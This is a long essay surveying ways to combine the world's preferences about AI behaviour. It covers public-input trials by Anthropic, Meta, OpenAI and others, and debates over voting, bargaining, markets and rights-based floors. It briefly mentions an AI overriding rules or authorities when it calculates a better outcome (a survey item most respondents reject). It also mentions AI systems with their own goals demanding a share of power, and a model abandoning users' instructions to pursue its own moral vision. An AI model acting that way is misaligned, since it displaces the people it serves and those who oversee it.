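A vote of the world's adults would leave out the roughly 2.4 billion people under 18, nearly 30% of humanity. It would also shift weight between countries. Nearly half of Niger's population is under 15, compared with about one in nine people in Japan, so Niger would count for much less than its share of humanity. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. That would restore the balance between countries, but parents might use those votes for their own interests. An AI interviewer could ask older children directly, though it would need safeguards against steering them.

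People who haven't been born yet can't state their preferences. If births continue at about 130 million a year, the people born over the next 65 years will outnumber everyone alive today. If each of them had an equal vote, whoever predicts what they will want would control most decisions. What they want will also depend on what people decide now. For example, a child who grows up with AI tutors may come to value them. A higher approval threshold for options that rule out later choices protects future people without requiring anyone to guess their opinions.

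Roughly a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet. Interviewers could record their views, unlike those of future people, but reaching them costs more. A chatbot that "talks to everybody" would start with the people who already have access to chatbots. Giving rural participants more weight to match the rural share of the population can't fully correct this, because rural people who answer online surveys may differ from their neighbours who can't.

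### Gabriel's case for principles with global support

People could look for principles that nearly everyone already accepts instead of choosing weights. Gabriel (2020) argues for this approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Even if philosophers were confident that they had found the true moral theory, he argues, they couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone, and building the theory into powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. The task is therefore to find a fair way of choosing principles despite the disagreement.

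Gabriel borrows Rawls's idea of overlapping consensus, which requires only that people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for one subject, here AI. They can do so for different reasons and still disagree about morality in general. One person may oppose torture because she believes life is sacred, and another because torture causes suffering.

Gabriel thinks it isn't enough for each society to apply its own principles to the AI it uses. Some oppressive practices have wide support within a society. Even decent societies come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. And advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions, as the internet has been.

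His main candidate for a global consensus is human rights. He cites scholars who find justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. However, the rights with the widest support mostly forbid doing certain things to a person, such as attacking her, and don't settle which goals an AI should put first. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but have much less support. Human rights also developed mainly to govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

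Published codes of AI ethics are another candidate. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 codes that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the codes differed on what these principles require. "Fair" AI, for example, can mean a system without biased errors or one whose profits are shared. Private companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI "may be premature".

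Gabriel also considers asking which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He expects them to want safety and human control, and perhaps to insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people first. They would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and an AI that helps to run a welfare system. This supports varying the rule by domain, though Gabriel doesn't work out which rule each domain would get.

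### When most people oppose a right

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to change one's religion. Saudi Arabia abstained when the General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948, partly because of that clause. Suppose 60% of the world's adults wanted chatbots to refuse to help anyone thinking of leaving a religion.

A defender of majority rule could argue that the declaration has no special claim to speak for humanity. European empires still ruled most of Africa in 1948, so hundreds of millions of people had no government of their own at the vote. The declaration's wording is also general, which gives whoever interprets it a lot of power. And if its authority comes from agreement, a 60% vote against one of its clauses suggests the agreement doesn't exist.

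A defender of rights would answer that a right is a claim that other people's preferences can't outweigh, however many there are. Strangers have no more authority over someone's faith than over the colour of her walls. Majorities also rely on rights, because a vote means little if people can't speak freely before it or change their minds after it.

Gabriel is closer to the second side. He says developers may need to build in limits on oppressive uses of AI even where a society widely supports those uses. He can defend such a limit by appeal to consensus as long as the rest of the world agrees with it. If most of humanity rejected the limit, he would need another reason for the right it protects, and overlapping consensus was supposed to avoid relying on contested reasons like that.

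A short list of rights could restrict what people vote on, with a high threshold for changing the list. The two sides could then leave most questions about AI to ordinary votes, though they would still argue over what goes on the list, and their philosophical dispute would remain unsettled.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Since 2022, several organisations have asked members of the public how AI should behave or who should control it. For each trial, it matters who took part, what the organisers asked, which aggregation rule they used, who chose that rule, and what the sponsor did with the result.

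In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that brings public input into decisions about technology, invited Americans to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. The participants matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but the recruiting company's tools couldn't match them by race. The researchers also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

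Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

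The aggregation rule was group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then gets a score:

Score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores only 0.29, even though about 72% of all participants support it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723. The score can't be higher than the lower of the two shares, so every statement they kept had at least 72% estimated support in each group.

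*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, but neither a bare majority nor the whole of the larger group could have put a statement into the constitution on its own. The objection is fairer for small minorities. A principle that 5% of participants all rejected would still have passed easily if everyone else liked it. The rule protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to identify them as a group.

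The number of groups also affects which statements pass. If Polis had found a third group, a statement with 86% support in all three would have scored 0.64 and missed the cutoff. The researchers used Polis's standard method for finding groups. They based the cutoff on the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, admitting public statements until they had the same number, so the number of ideas in the company's document partly determined how much agreement a public statement needed.

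Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from Anthropic and one from the public. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, which drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Most were original, though some resembled parts of the declaration. For example, one in the list that Anthropic (2023) published asks for responses that treat people "with respect and dignity". The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well on language and maths.

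The rule left statements that divided the groups out of the constitution instead of seeking a compromise. Participants agreed about most things, so plenty of principles remained, but the model got no public guidance on the questions where people differ most. Huang and colleagues also left the model to handle conflicts between principles, though they said that doing this in practice would need much more human input.

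Anthropic later added a principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, the company replaced its 2023 list with a new constitution that favours broad principles over specific rules (Fortune, 2026). The public's contribution to the models people used was therefore small, and the company could rewrite the document that contained it.

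### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has consulted more people, in more countries, since it began its Community Forums in 2022. Meta lists forums on climate misinformation, harassment in virtual worlds and AI, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The largest took place in December 2022 and involved 6,488 people in 32 countries. The forums on generative AI have been smaller:

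| Forum | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
| 2024, AI agents | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| 2025, AI agents | 503 | India, United States |
| 2025, AI glasses | 319 | United States |

Meta and Stanford recruit a representative sample in each country and provide technology, internet access and childcare to participants who need them. Participants read briefing materials, discuss proposals by video in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. An AI moderator manages the speaking queue.

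In this method, deliberative polling, participants score each proposal separately, and Stanford reports the average score and the percentages for and against. The method doesn't choose a winner, and two conflicting proposals can both get majority support. Meta's staff then decide what the results mean for the company's products, without a published aggregation rule.

Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum's results guided features that tell users about AI activity and helped a team choose a more neutral default style. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that a chatbot could use past conversations as long as users knew about it, and Meta says this informed its approach to chatbot memory. It also says the 2022 forum contributed directly to a tool that automatically mutes speech in virtual worlds.

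In *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the lab promised more disclosure of how Meta acts on the results, and calls with past participants to explain them. But Meta's accounts of the 2024 forum and the 2025 forum on AI agents, both updated in March 2026, describe what people said without naming any product that changed as a result. Meta says implementation can take time. That is reasonable for long-term questions, but the delay makes it hard for outsiders to check the forums' influence.

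The 2025 forum on agents was industry-wide and also involved Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to independent agents if people could give final approval. So they wanted stricter controls for some tasks than for others, although the organisers counted their answers the same way for every task.

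### Who should decide about AI glasses

The forum on AI glasses came closest to testing whether people want different decision-makers in different domains. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how the 319 Americans answered when asked who should decide how people use the glasses in public, at work or school, and in private. After discussion, support was:

| Who should decide | In public | At work or school | In private |
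|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, guided by social norms | 68% | 49% | 84% |
| The workplace or school | not asked | 80% | not asked |
| Companies | 24% | 34% | 15% |
| Governments | 39% | 36% | 15% |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 24% | 17% | 45% |

The answers differ by setting, much as the housemates' decisions would. People want to make their own choices at home and are willing to let an institution set the rules in its own building. Discussion raised support for letting workplaces and schools decide from 63% to 80%, and support for individual choice in private from 70% to 84%.

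The result for public places is harder to accept at face value, because someone who wears the glasses on a bus may record everyone else on it. If each wearer decides, the other passengers have no say. Many participants worried about recording people without their consent. But many also distrusted the government's motives and competence, and some doubted that anyone could enforce the rules.

Participants judged who should decide, not how a group should combine its members' votes. The survey doesn't distinguish, for example, between workplace rules set by the owner, by a staff poll and by unanimous consent. The sponsor sells AI glasses, which gives it an interest in answers that favour individual choice. Stanford's involvement, an advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials, and a control group that took only the surveys reduce that concern.

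### The Global Dialogues surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that ask people around the world about AI. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Only 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The gap suggests that many people think an AI could make good decisions but don't want it to take over.

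The organisers report the percentage of respondents who agree with each statement, but they don't apply a rule to turn those percentages into a decision. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on them for advisory reports and plans to buy technology. This is the project's own account of its influence, and it shows that institutions consulted the surveys but not that they followed them.

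### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

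OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by having one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the spec than it appears. OpenAI points out that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Where a rule was vague, the model may have relied on what people usually like. Some of the agreement would then come from the model's training rather than from the written rule.

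OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as how a model should treat an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but this approach would be hard to scale.

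OpenAI's staff made the final decisions instead of using either version as the final aggregation rule. They reviewed the proposals alongside the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks the survey couldn't measure, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it says a process with so many automated steps may not offer enough legitimacy.

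The spec arranges its instructions in a hierarchy, and OpenAI says the higher up a change was, the less likely it was to adopt it. This informally resembles a higher threshold of support for more basic rules. But people normally know how much support a threshold requires, and here OpenAI's staff could refuse a change however many participants wanted it.

OpenAI has since said it is still investing in collective alignment. In the 2025 survey, it focused on shared preferences. It suggested that later work could produce several default behaviours for people with different values, which would reduce the need to combine their preferences.

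### The Citizens' Track and other recent exercises

In July 2026 campaigners launched a white paper for a Citizens' Track on AI in connection with the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That dialogue is a meeting of governments and other organisations, unrelated to the Global Dialogues surveys. The campaign wants community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to become part of how countries govern AI. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

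The campaign published recommendations for the next UN dialogue at the end of July. In September it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, so it is too early to say who will take part, how the assemblies will combine their views, or what the UN will do with those views. One of the campaign's goals is for community decisions about AI to include "everyone who they affect", which gives people a say because they have a stake in the decision. A global assembly that chose its members by population would use a different principle, and the campaign will need a way to combine the two.

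Other exercises addressed particular laws and places. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado, who considered proposals from Colorado's law on automated decisions. By June 2026 the state had repealed and replaced its AI law, as Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, which also lists newer efforts in Utah, California and Snohomish. Rose, who previously worked on governance at Meta, says that companies and governments often saw the early exercises as "nice to have" and kept them apart from the decisions that mattered. He hopes that public anger about AI will change that, and proposes moving from advice to oversight.

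### How far the samples speak for the world

None of these samples represents the whole world. Meta's 2022 forum covered 32 countries, but its later forums on AI covered at most five each. Anthropic's trial included only Americans. OpenAI's participants came from more places, but the English requirement excluded most of the world's population.

How OpenAI selected its sample matters more than the sample's small size relative to the global population, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. A yes-or-no poll of 1,000 people chosen at random from the whole world would usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure. A poll of a million volunteers who all read English could be much further off.

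The mix of countries in a sample can greatly change the result. In Stanford's figures, 47% of Americans thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after the 2025 discussions, compared with 83% of Indians and 89% of Nigerians in 2024. If 80% of everyone outside the United States thought so, a sample that was one-third American, like OpenAI's, would give a worldwide figure of 69%. Counting Americans at their actual 4% of the world's population would give 79%.

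Larger samples would also make estimates for smaller groups more accurate. If a survey of 1,000 people includes 20 Kenyans, its estimate for Kenya could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that, as with predicted votes, a total can be correct even when the estimates for groups within it are far off.

None of the completed trials formally varied its aggregation rule by topic. Anthropic's trial required agreement across opinion groups for every principle, and the surveys and forums reported percentages for every question. OpenAI came closest to varying its rule, since it was more reluctant to change its most basic rules than its others. The forum on AI glasses shows that Americans want different people to decide in different settings, but no trial has yet asked people which decisions should need a majority,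 a consensus or only their own consent.

| Trial | Who took part | What they judged | Aggregation rule | Who chose the rule | What the sponsor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | principles for a chatbot | agreement across two opinion groups | the researchers | trained a research model; later added one principle to Claude 3's constitution |
| Meta's forums, 2022–2025 | 257 to 6,488 people, in one to 32 countries | proposals about Meta's products and AI | none; support for each proposal | Stanford's polling method, with Meta interpreting the results | credits the 2022 and 2023 forums with specific changes |
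| Global Dialogues | people around the world | attitudes to AI | none; percentages who agree | the organisers | shared findings with companies and governments |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | answers to sensitive prompts | no fixed formula; models and researchers drafted changes | OpenAI | adopted some changes, postponed or rejected others |
| Colorado law poll, 2025 | 254 Americans | proposals from a state AI law | none; a survey after discussion | Stanford's polling method | compared the results with control groups |
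| Citizens' Track, 2026 | not yet decided | AI governance | not yet decided | not yet decided | made recommendations for the next UN dialogue |

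## Objections to combining preferences centrally, and the alternatives

The organisers of these trials asked different people and counted their answers differently, but they all thought the public's views were worth collecting in one place. Some critics would rather let people trade, negotiate or govern themselves separately. Others would hold AI to standards that no vote can change.

### Deep Democracy

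In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, an August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Tyler John makes an unusually ambitious case for combining everybody's preferences. The post concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work.

John starts with someone who wants the long-run future to go well by her own values, and is tempted to build those values into AGI. He gives three reasons why she might not. More powerful people will probably build AGI, so she probably won't be able to choose its values. Imposing her values on everyone would be coercive. And if everybody tried this, they would race to finish first and destroy much of what they were competing for.

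He argues that her next-best option is to have AGI follow a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". A value function says how good someone thinks each possible outcome would be. The result of this process, which he calls Deep Democracy, depends on how much people care about something as well as how many of them do. John adds that nobody would need to race, because the outcome would be the same whoever built AGI first. That is true only if every likely winner would hand the decision over to this process.

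He also sees the proposal as a hedge. Suppose you think one possible use of the universe's resources is 10²⁰ times better than any other, and hardly anyone agrees. If the majority decides everything, you lose almost all of that value. If people with each view control part of the future and your share is a thousandth, you get a thousandth of your ideal, which is still 10¹⁷ times better than the majority's plan. John admits that someone with a good chance of becoming dictator might prefer to gamble on taking full control.

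A commenter asked John how this would work if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature, and 50% cared about neither. John likes Nash bargaining. In his simplified version, everyone rates each outcome from 1 to 10, the ratings for each outcome are multiplied together, and the outcome with the highest product wins. He thought that if the 1% and the 49% wanted exactly opposite things, the 1% would only slightly reduce how much nature spread. But the two groups could often find a compromise, such as spreading nature while looking after the animals' welfare, or spreading only forms of life that can't suffer.

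We can work out how much protection this gives the 1%. Take 100 people, and suppose the one who cares about animals rates untouched nature at 1 and the compromise at 9, while the 49 rate untouched nature at 10. Switching to the compromise multiplies her part of the product by nine. If the 49 rate the compromise at r, it wins when:

9 × (r ÷ 10)⁴⁹ > 1

This means r must be above about 9.56, so the compromise wins if each of the 49 loses less than 0.44 points. Under the sum, they could lose only 0.16 points each. In a majority vote, the compromise would lose 49–1 if it left them any worse off. John's rule therefore helps very small minorities, but mostly when doing so takes little from everyone else.

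Another commenter, who had used Nash bargaining to divide a budget between moral worldviews, found that the results depended heavily on the default, or no-agreement point. In his example, suffering everywhere matters under one worldview, and only what happens locally matters under the other. Measured from the status quo, option A scores 2 points under the first worldview and 10 under the second, while option B scores 4 and 6, so B wins with a product of 24 to A's 20. Measured from the worst possible outcome, A scores 10,002 and 12, while B scores 10,004 and 8, so A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000, although nobody's preferences have changed. John accepted that defaults are a problem and said he hadn't given them much thought.

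He also said that Deep Democracy is more of an ideal than a mechanism. A central vote might achieve it, but so might AI systems that bargain on behalf of different people, or markets in which everyone has roughly equal wealth.

### Trade with fairer incomes

Fin Moorhouse, a research fellow at Forethought who posts as finm, thinks markets deserve more credit. In a reply to John, he doubted that anyone will ever choose the values of "the AGI". He argued that companies sell models that customers adapt to many uses, and that in most of them the model follows somebody's specific instructions. A model that kept interrupting its work to pursue a grand moral vision would lose its customers. If one person did somehow control all-powerful AI, Moorhouse would rather she gave the power away than used it democratically.

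He also questioned whether the world needs a central process to prevent chaos. Countries have no government above them, but they usually compromise because war is so destructive.

Moorhouse thinks trade already combines preferences in fine detail. Suppose Omar has the largest bedroom in the shared house and would give it up for €30 a month, while Ines would pay €80 for it. If she pays him €50, both are better off, without anyone having to interview them or compare their happiness. People make billions of such exchanges. But if Ines had only €20 to spare, Omar would keep the room even if she needed it much more. Moorhouse therefore proposes redistributing wealth, potentially a lot of it, and reserving voting for cases where a central process is necessary or valuable.

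John strongly agreed that trade combines preferences well when people are economically equal. After several exchanges, Moorhouse said he was more sympathetic to John's argument, and both preferred methods that account for how strongly people feel to plain majority rule. Moorhouse still pointed out that Nash bargaining can produce far less total benefit than the best available option. For example, it selects an option that gives two people 1 point each (a product of 1) over one that gives them 1,000 and 0.0009 (a product of 0.9). John replied that this has to be accepted in order to give everyone's values some weight without comparing one person's utility with another's.

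Someone who favours central aggregation can also reply that redistribution needs a collective decision about how much to redistribute, and that people with most of the money have little reason to sell that decision to those without it. Ines cannot buy herself a criminal law either. Trade can replace many votes, but only after people have voted on everyone's starting wealth.

### Whether markets and democracy would survive advanced AI

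Moorhouse's alternative relies on institutions that AI might weaken. In an August 2026 paper, Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, go through the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask which would still hold with advanced AI, explosive industrial growth and the settlement of space. They think most would:

| Argument | In the far future | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Markets draw out what people know and want | still holds | people reveal much of it only by choosing |
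| Markets allocate goods efficiently | probably stronger | AI makes it cheaper to strike and enforce deals |
| Competition rewards innovation | holds while there are new ideas to find | firms that improve still replace those that don't |
| Voters pool their information | weaker | individual predictions become very accurate |
| Elected leaders fund public goods | still holds | buying off a majority remains expensive |
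| Democracy makes promises of redistribution believable | uncertain | nobody knows whether revolt will become easier or harder |
| Elections correct mistakes | stronger | policies are more uncertain, and bad rulers could live much longer |
| Democracy helps people who disagree to compromise | stronger | there may be more kinds of minds, and conflict would do more damage |

The argument about information challenges any plan to interview everybody. Goldstein and Salib follow the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is tacit, meaning people can't put it into words. Someone may not know what she would give up for a shorter commute until she sees two flats and their rents. Hayek's stronger view is that there is no such fact until she chooses. A machine could therefore talk to her for two hours, as Altman imagines, and still not learn what she would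 give up. An aggregator could give people budgets and make them choose, as quadratic voting does, but it would then be using the market's method instead of interviewing them.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a perfect AI planner couldn't reach a more efficient outcome than a well-functioning market. If there are no market failures such as pollution or monopoly, trade leads to an outcome that is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. At best, the planner could reach such an outcome using fewer resources. But giving nearly everything to one person can also be Pareto efficient. Under the welfare theorems, governments can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth before people trade, but the theorems provide no way to choose among those outcomes, which an aggregation rule is supposed to provide.

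The point about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which studies how leaders stay in power. Suppose a leader has €1 billion to spend. If she needs the support of 1,000 officers, she can give them €1 million each. If she needs the support of five million voters, she can give them only €200 each, and they would rather she spent the money on a clean water system that is worth €500 to each of them. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change this.

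Redistribution is less certain. In the model Goldstein and Salib use, poor people who could revolt now don't trust the rich to keep sharing wealth once the threat of revolt has passed. Extending the vote solves this because the vote is hard to take back. If AI made revolt impossible, though, elites would have less reason to offer the vote or to respect it. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons could strengthen citizens, and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share. They also expect voters who lose their jobs to AI to insist on redistribution. If one company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or expropriate it.

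That last step assumes that officials will still carry out what voters decide. The writer Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries that democracy may depend on most people doing valuable work that they can withhold. Goldstein and Salib answer that the state would still need cooperation from whoever owns the AI systems it taxes. This is reassuring if ownership is widespread, but if only a handful of people own the systems, the state has much less need for everyone else's cooperation.

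Ordinary voting would also need new rules. AI systems may be cheap to copy, and their makers can shape their political views. If every AI could vote in a country of ten million voters, anyone who could afford to run eleven million copies could win every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding systems that only act for a particular person, since that person already votes. If some AI systems had preferences of their own, the law could cap their combined share of the vote or limit how fast they reproduce. Goldstein and Salib think a constitution would need to protect many of these rules from ordinary majorities, so even their defence of familiar democracy sets a higher threshold for some decisions than for others.

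### Agreed norms and wiser values

John and Moorhouse both want people to get more of what they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong starting point. Among other things, it criticises the idea that an AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Part of their argument concerns measurement. Researchers often assume that people choose noisily but rationally:

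Probability of choosing c ∝ e^(β × U(c))

U(c) is the expected utility of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train chatbots is the same formula with only two options. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same, because the minus signs cancel. So if someone usually picks sofas, we can't tell from her choices alone whether she loves sofas, or hates them and is very bad at getting what she wants. We dismiss the second explanation because of what we already believe about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that making the machine favour simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem.

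They also doubt that one number can represent everything a person values. Someone might be torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician. If she valued the two careers equally on a single scale, an extra €100 a year for nursing would settle the choice. It probably wouldn't, because she hasn't worked out how to weigh helping patients against making music, and she may never do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values like these, and that the preferences change with time and context.

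They would instead have everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate standards that suit its role. A pupil might want a tutor to write her essay and still agree that tutors shouldn't write essays. Adding up pupils' preferences would produce a tutor that does their homework, while asking them to agree on a norm for tutors might not. The result would be many AI systems, each following the norms people have agreed on for it, rather than a single AI aligned with all of humanity.

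This comes close to using different rules for different domains, with each system's role defining its domain. Defenders of aggregation can reply that negotiators don't always agree, so they still have to choose how many of them must consent. Halpern and colleagues made a similar point about written constitutions. Still, people can probably agree more easily on how a tutor should behave than on what the world should be like, and different roles could use different thresholds for consent.

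In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed another replacement for preferences. In their method, a chatbot asks people how an AI should respond in a difficult situation and then looks for the value behind each answer. Someone who says "tell the girl to obey her parents" may care most about her having adults she can rely on. Other participants then read about people who moved from one value to another in that situation, and say whether those people became wiser. The answers form a map with arrows pointing towards the values participants consider wiser. The researchers tried this with 500 Americans on divisive subjects including abortion, and almost nine in ten thought the map was fair.

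The method asks people what is wise instead of what to do, but the result still depends on how many people give each answer. If most people think that obedience is wiser than independence, the arrows will point towards obedience. Supporters can reply that people from opposing camps may agree about what is wise more often than about what to do, and the trial offers some support for this. But the trial included only Americans, so it can't show that the method would also work between countries.

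### Many authorities for many systems

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues don't think people need to agree on values. In their theory of appropriateness, also from 2024, someone deciding how to behave mostly asks what a person like her does in a situation like this. For example, she jokes with friends in ways she wouldn't at a funeral. Such conventions last because people approve of those who follow them and criticise or punish those who don't. They let people with very different beliefs live alongside each other.

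An AI would similarly need to learn what is appropriate in each setting, which no single list of values could specify. Leibo and colleagues therefore favour polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities set rules for the systems used in their own areas. A school could govern its AI tutors, a hospital its diagnostic tools and a religious community its study aids. If one authority made a bad rule, the others would not have to adopt it and could learn from the mistake.

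Local authorities can also be oppressive. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that gets built. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but most voters believe Islam will send people to hell, so the mosque probably won't get built. Being able to build it in another town may not help them much. Masley calls this kind of majority rule homogenising democracy, in which the majority discovers the "true" values and makes everybody live by them. He prefers pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different ideas of a good life restrain their government without imposing those ideas on one another.

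A supporter of central aggregation would add that overlapping authorities need someone to settle disputes about which of them is in charge. The case of the author whose book mocked a religion raises this problem, because it could be classed as personal, national or global. Leibo and colleagues can reply that countries, courts and professions already share authority untidily and often manage without a single body above them.

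### Standards that don't depend on popularity

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to the values being combined. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary. They also count well over two billion adults living in countries where most people reject homosexuality. They argue that if AI faithfully reflected opinions like these, it would endorse practices that the major AI companies publicly condemn.

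They don't think rich democracies are exempt, and cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Masley gives an American example, a poll in which more people viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively. He is glad that the main chatbots disagree with the people who view Davis positively.

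Kazeev and Phan therefore want a floor that public opinion can't lower. The AI should be as competent as possible, subject to three constraints:

- Accuracy: it should be right about the facts.
- Honesty: it should not say things it represents as false, or mislead people to win their approval.
- Lawfulness: it should not help people to bribe officials, fabricate evidence or gain arbitrary power.

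A model may not break a constraint, even to bring about a good outcome. It can help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a satisfied customer. It also may not exaggerate how well a medicine works, even if this would persuade a patient to take it and make her healthier. Refusing a request always satisfies every constraint but helps nobody, so Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a last resort.

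They allow wide disagreement above the floor. They think a model should adapt its language and manners to the user, and should present a range of reasonable views on questions where neither side is plainly correct, such as economic growth against conservation. They reject only adaptations that fall below the floor, such as advising someone to pay a bribe because everybody else does.

A defender of aggregation could answer that people say they want accurate, honest AI, but annotators reward answers that flatter them. On this view, developers could fix the problem by asking people what they want after careful thought. Kazeev and Phan accept that this would help, and they describe the floor as what people aspire to on reflection. But they don't want accuracy to depend on any preference, even an idealised one. They criticise Yudkowsky's proposal because its test of success is still what humanity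 would want. They also separate the legitimacy of a procedure from the quality of its results, since majorities have often voted for discrimination. For the same reason, they don't trust the negotiations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, where people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement.

When critics call the floor a Western invention, Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion, such as facts for accuracy and results for competence. This works well for vaccines. But they also want the floor to stop AI from endorsing caste segregation, and accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness don't require equality. They also write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated". A model could truthfully describe a discriminatory law and competently help an official apply it. To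 rule this out, they would need to add something like human rights, which people would dispute more than the value of accuracy.

### Refusing to criticise religion

If 60% of the world's adults wanted AI systems to refuse to criticise religion and the other 40% objected, the five approaches would handle the disagreement differently.

For Deep Democracy, take 100 people who rate three policies from 1 to 10, as John suggests:

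| Policy | Rating by the 60 | Rating by the 40 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse for everyone | 10 | 2 | 680 | about 10⁷² |
| Refuse unless an adult switches this off | 5 | 8 | 620 | about 10⁷⁸ |
| Answer anyone who asks | 1 | 10 | 460 | 10⁴⁰ |

A majority vote and the sum would both impose refusal on everyone. The product would choose the switch, which gives each side something. But if the 60 in the majority disliked the switch enough to rate it below about 4, the product would also choose refusal for everyone. The majority would then get its way because its members strongly object to what their neighbours read, or say they do.

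Under Moorhouse's approach, companies would sell respectful chatbots to people who want them and blunter ones to everybody else. Believers could also pay a company to stop selling the blunt version. Redistribution would make it harder for a few rich people to do this, but believers, as 60% of the world, would still have a lot of money between them. A large country could have the same effect by letting a company sell there only if its model refuses in every country.

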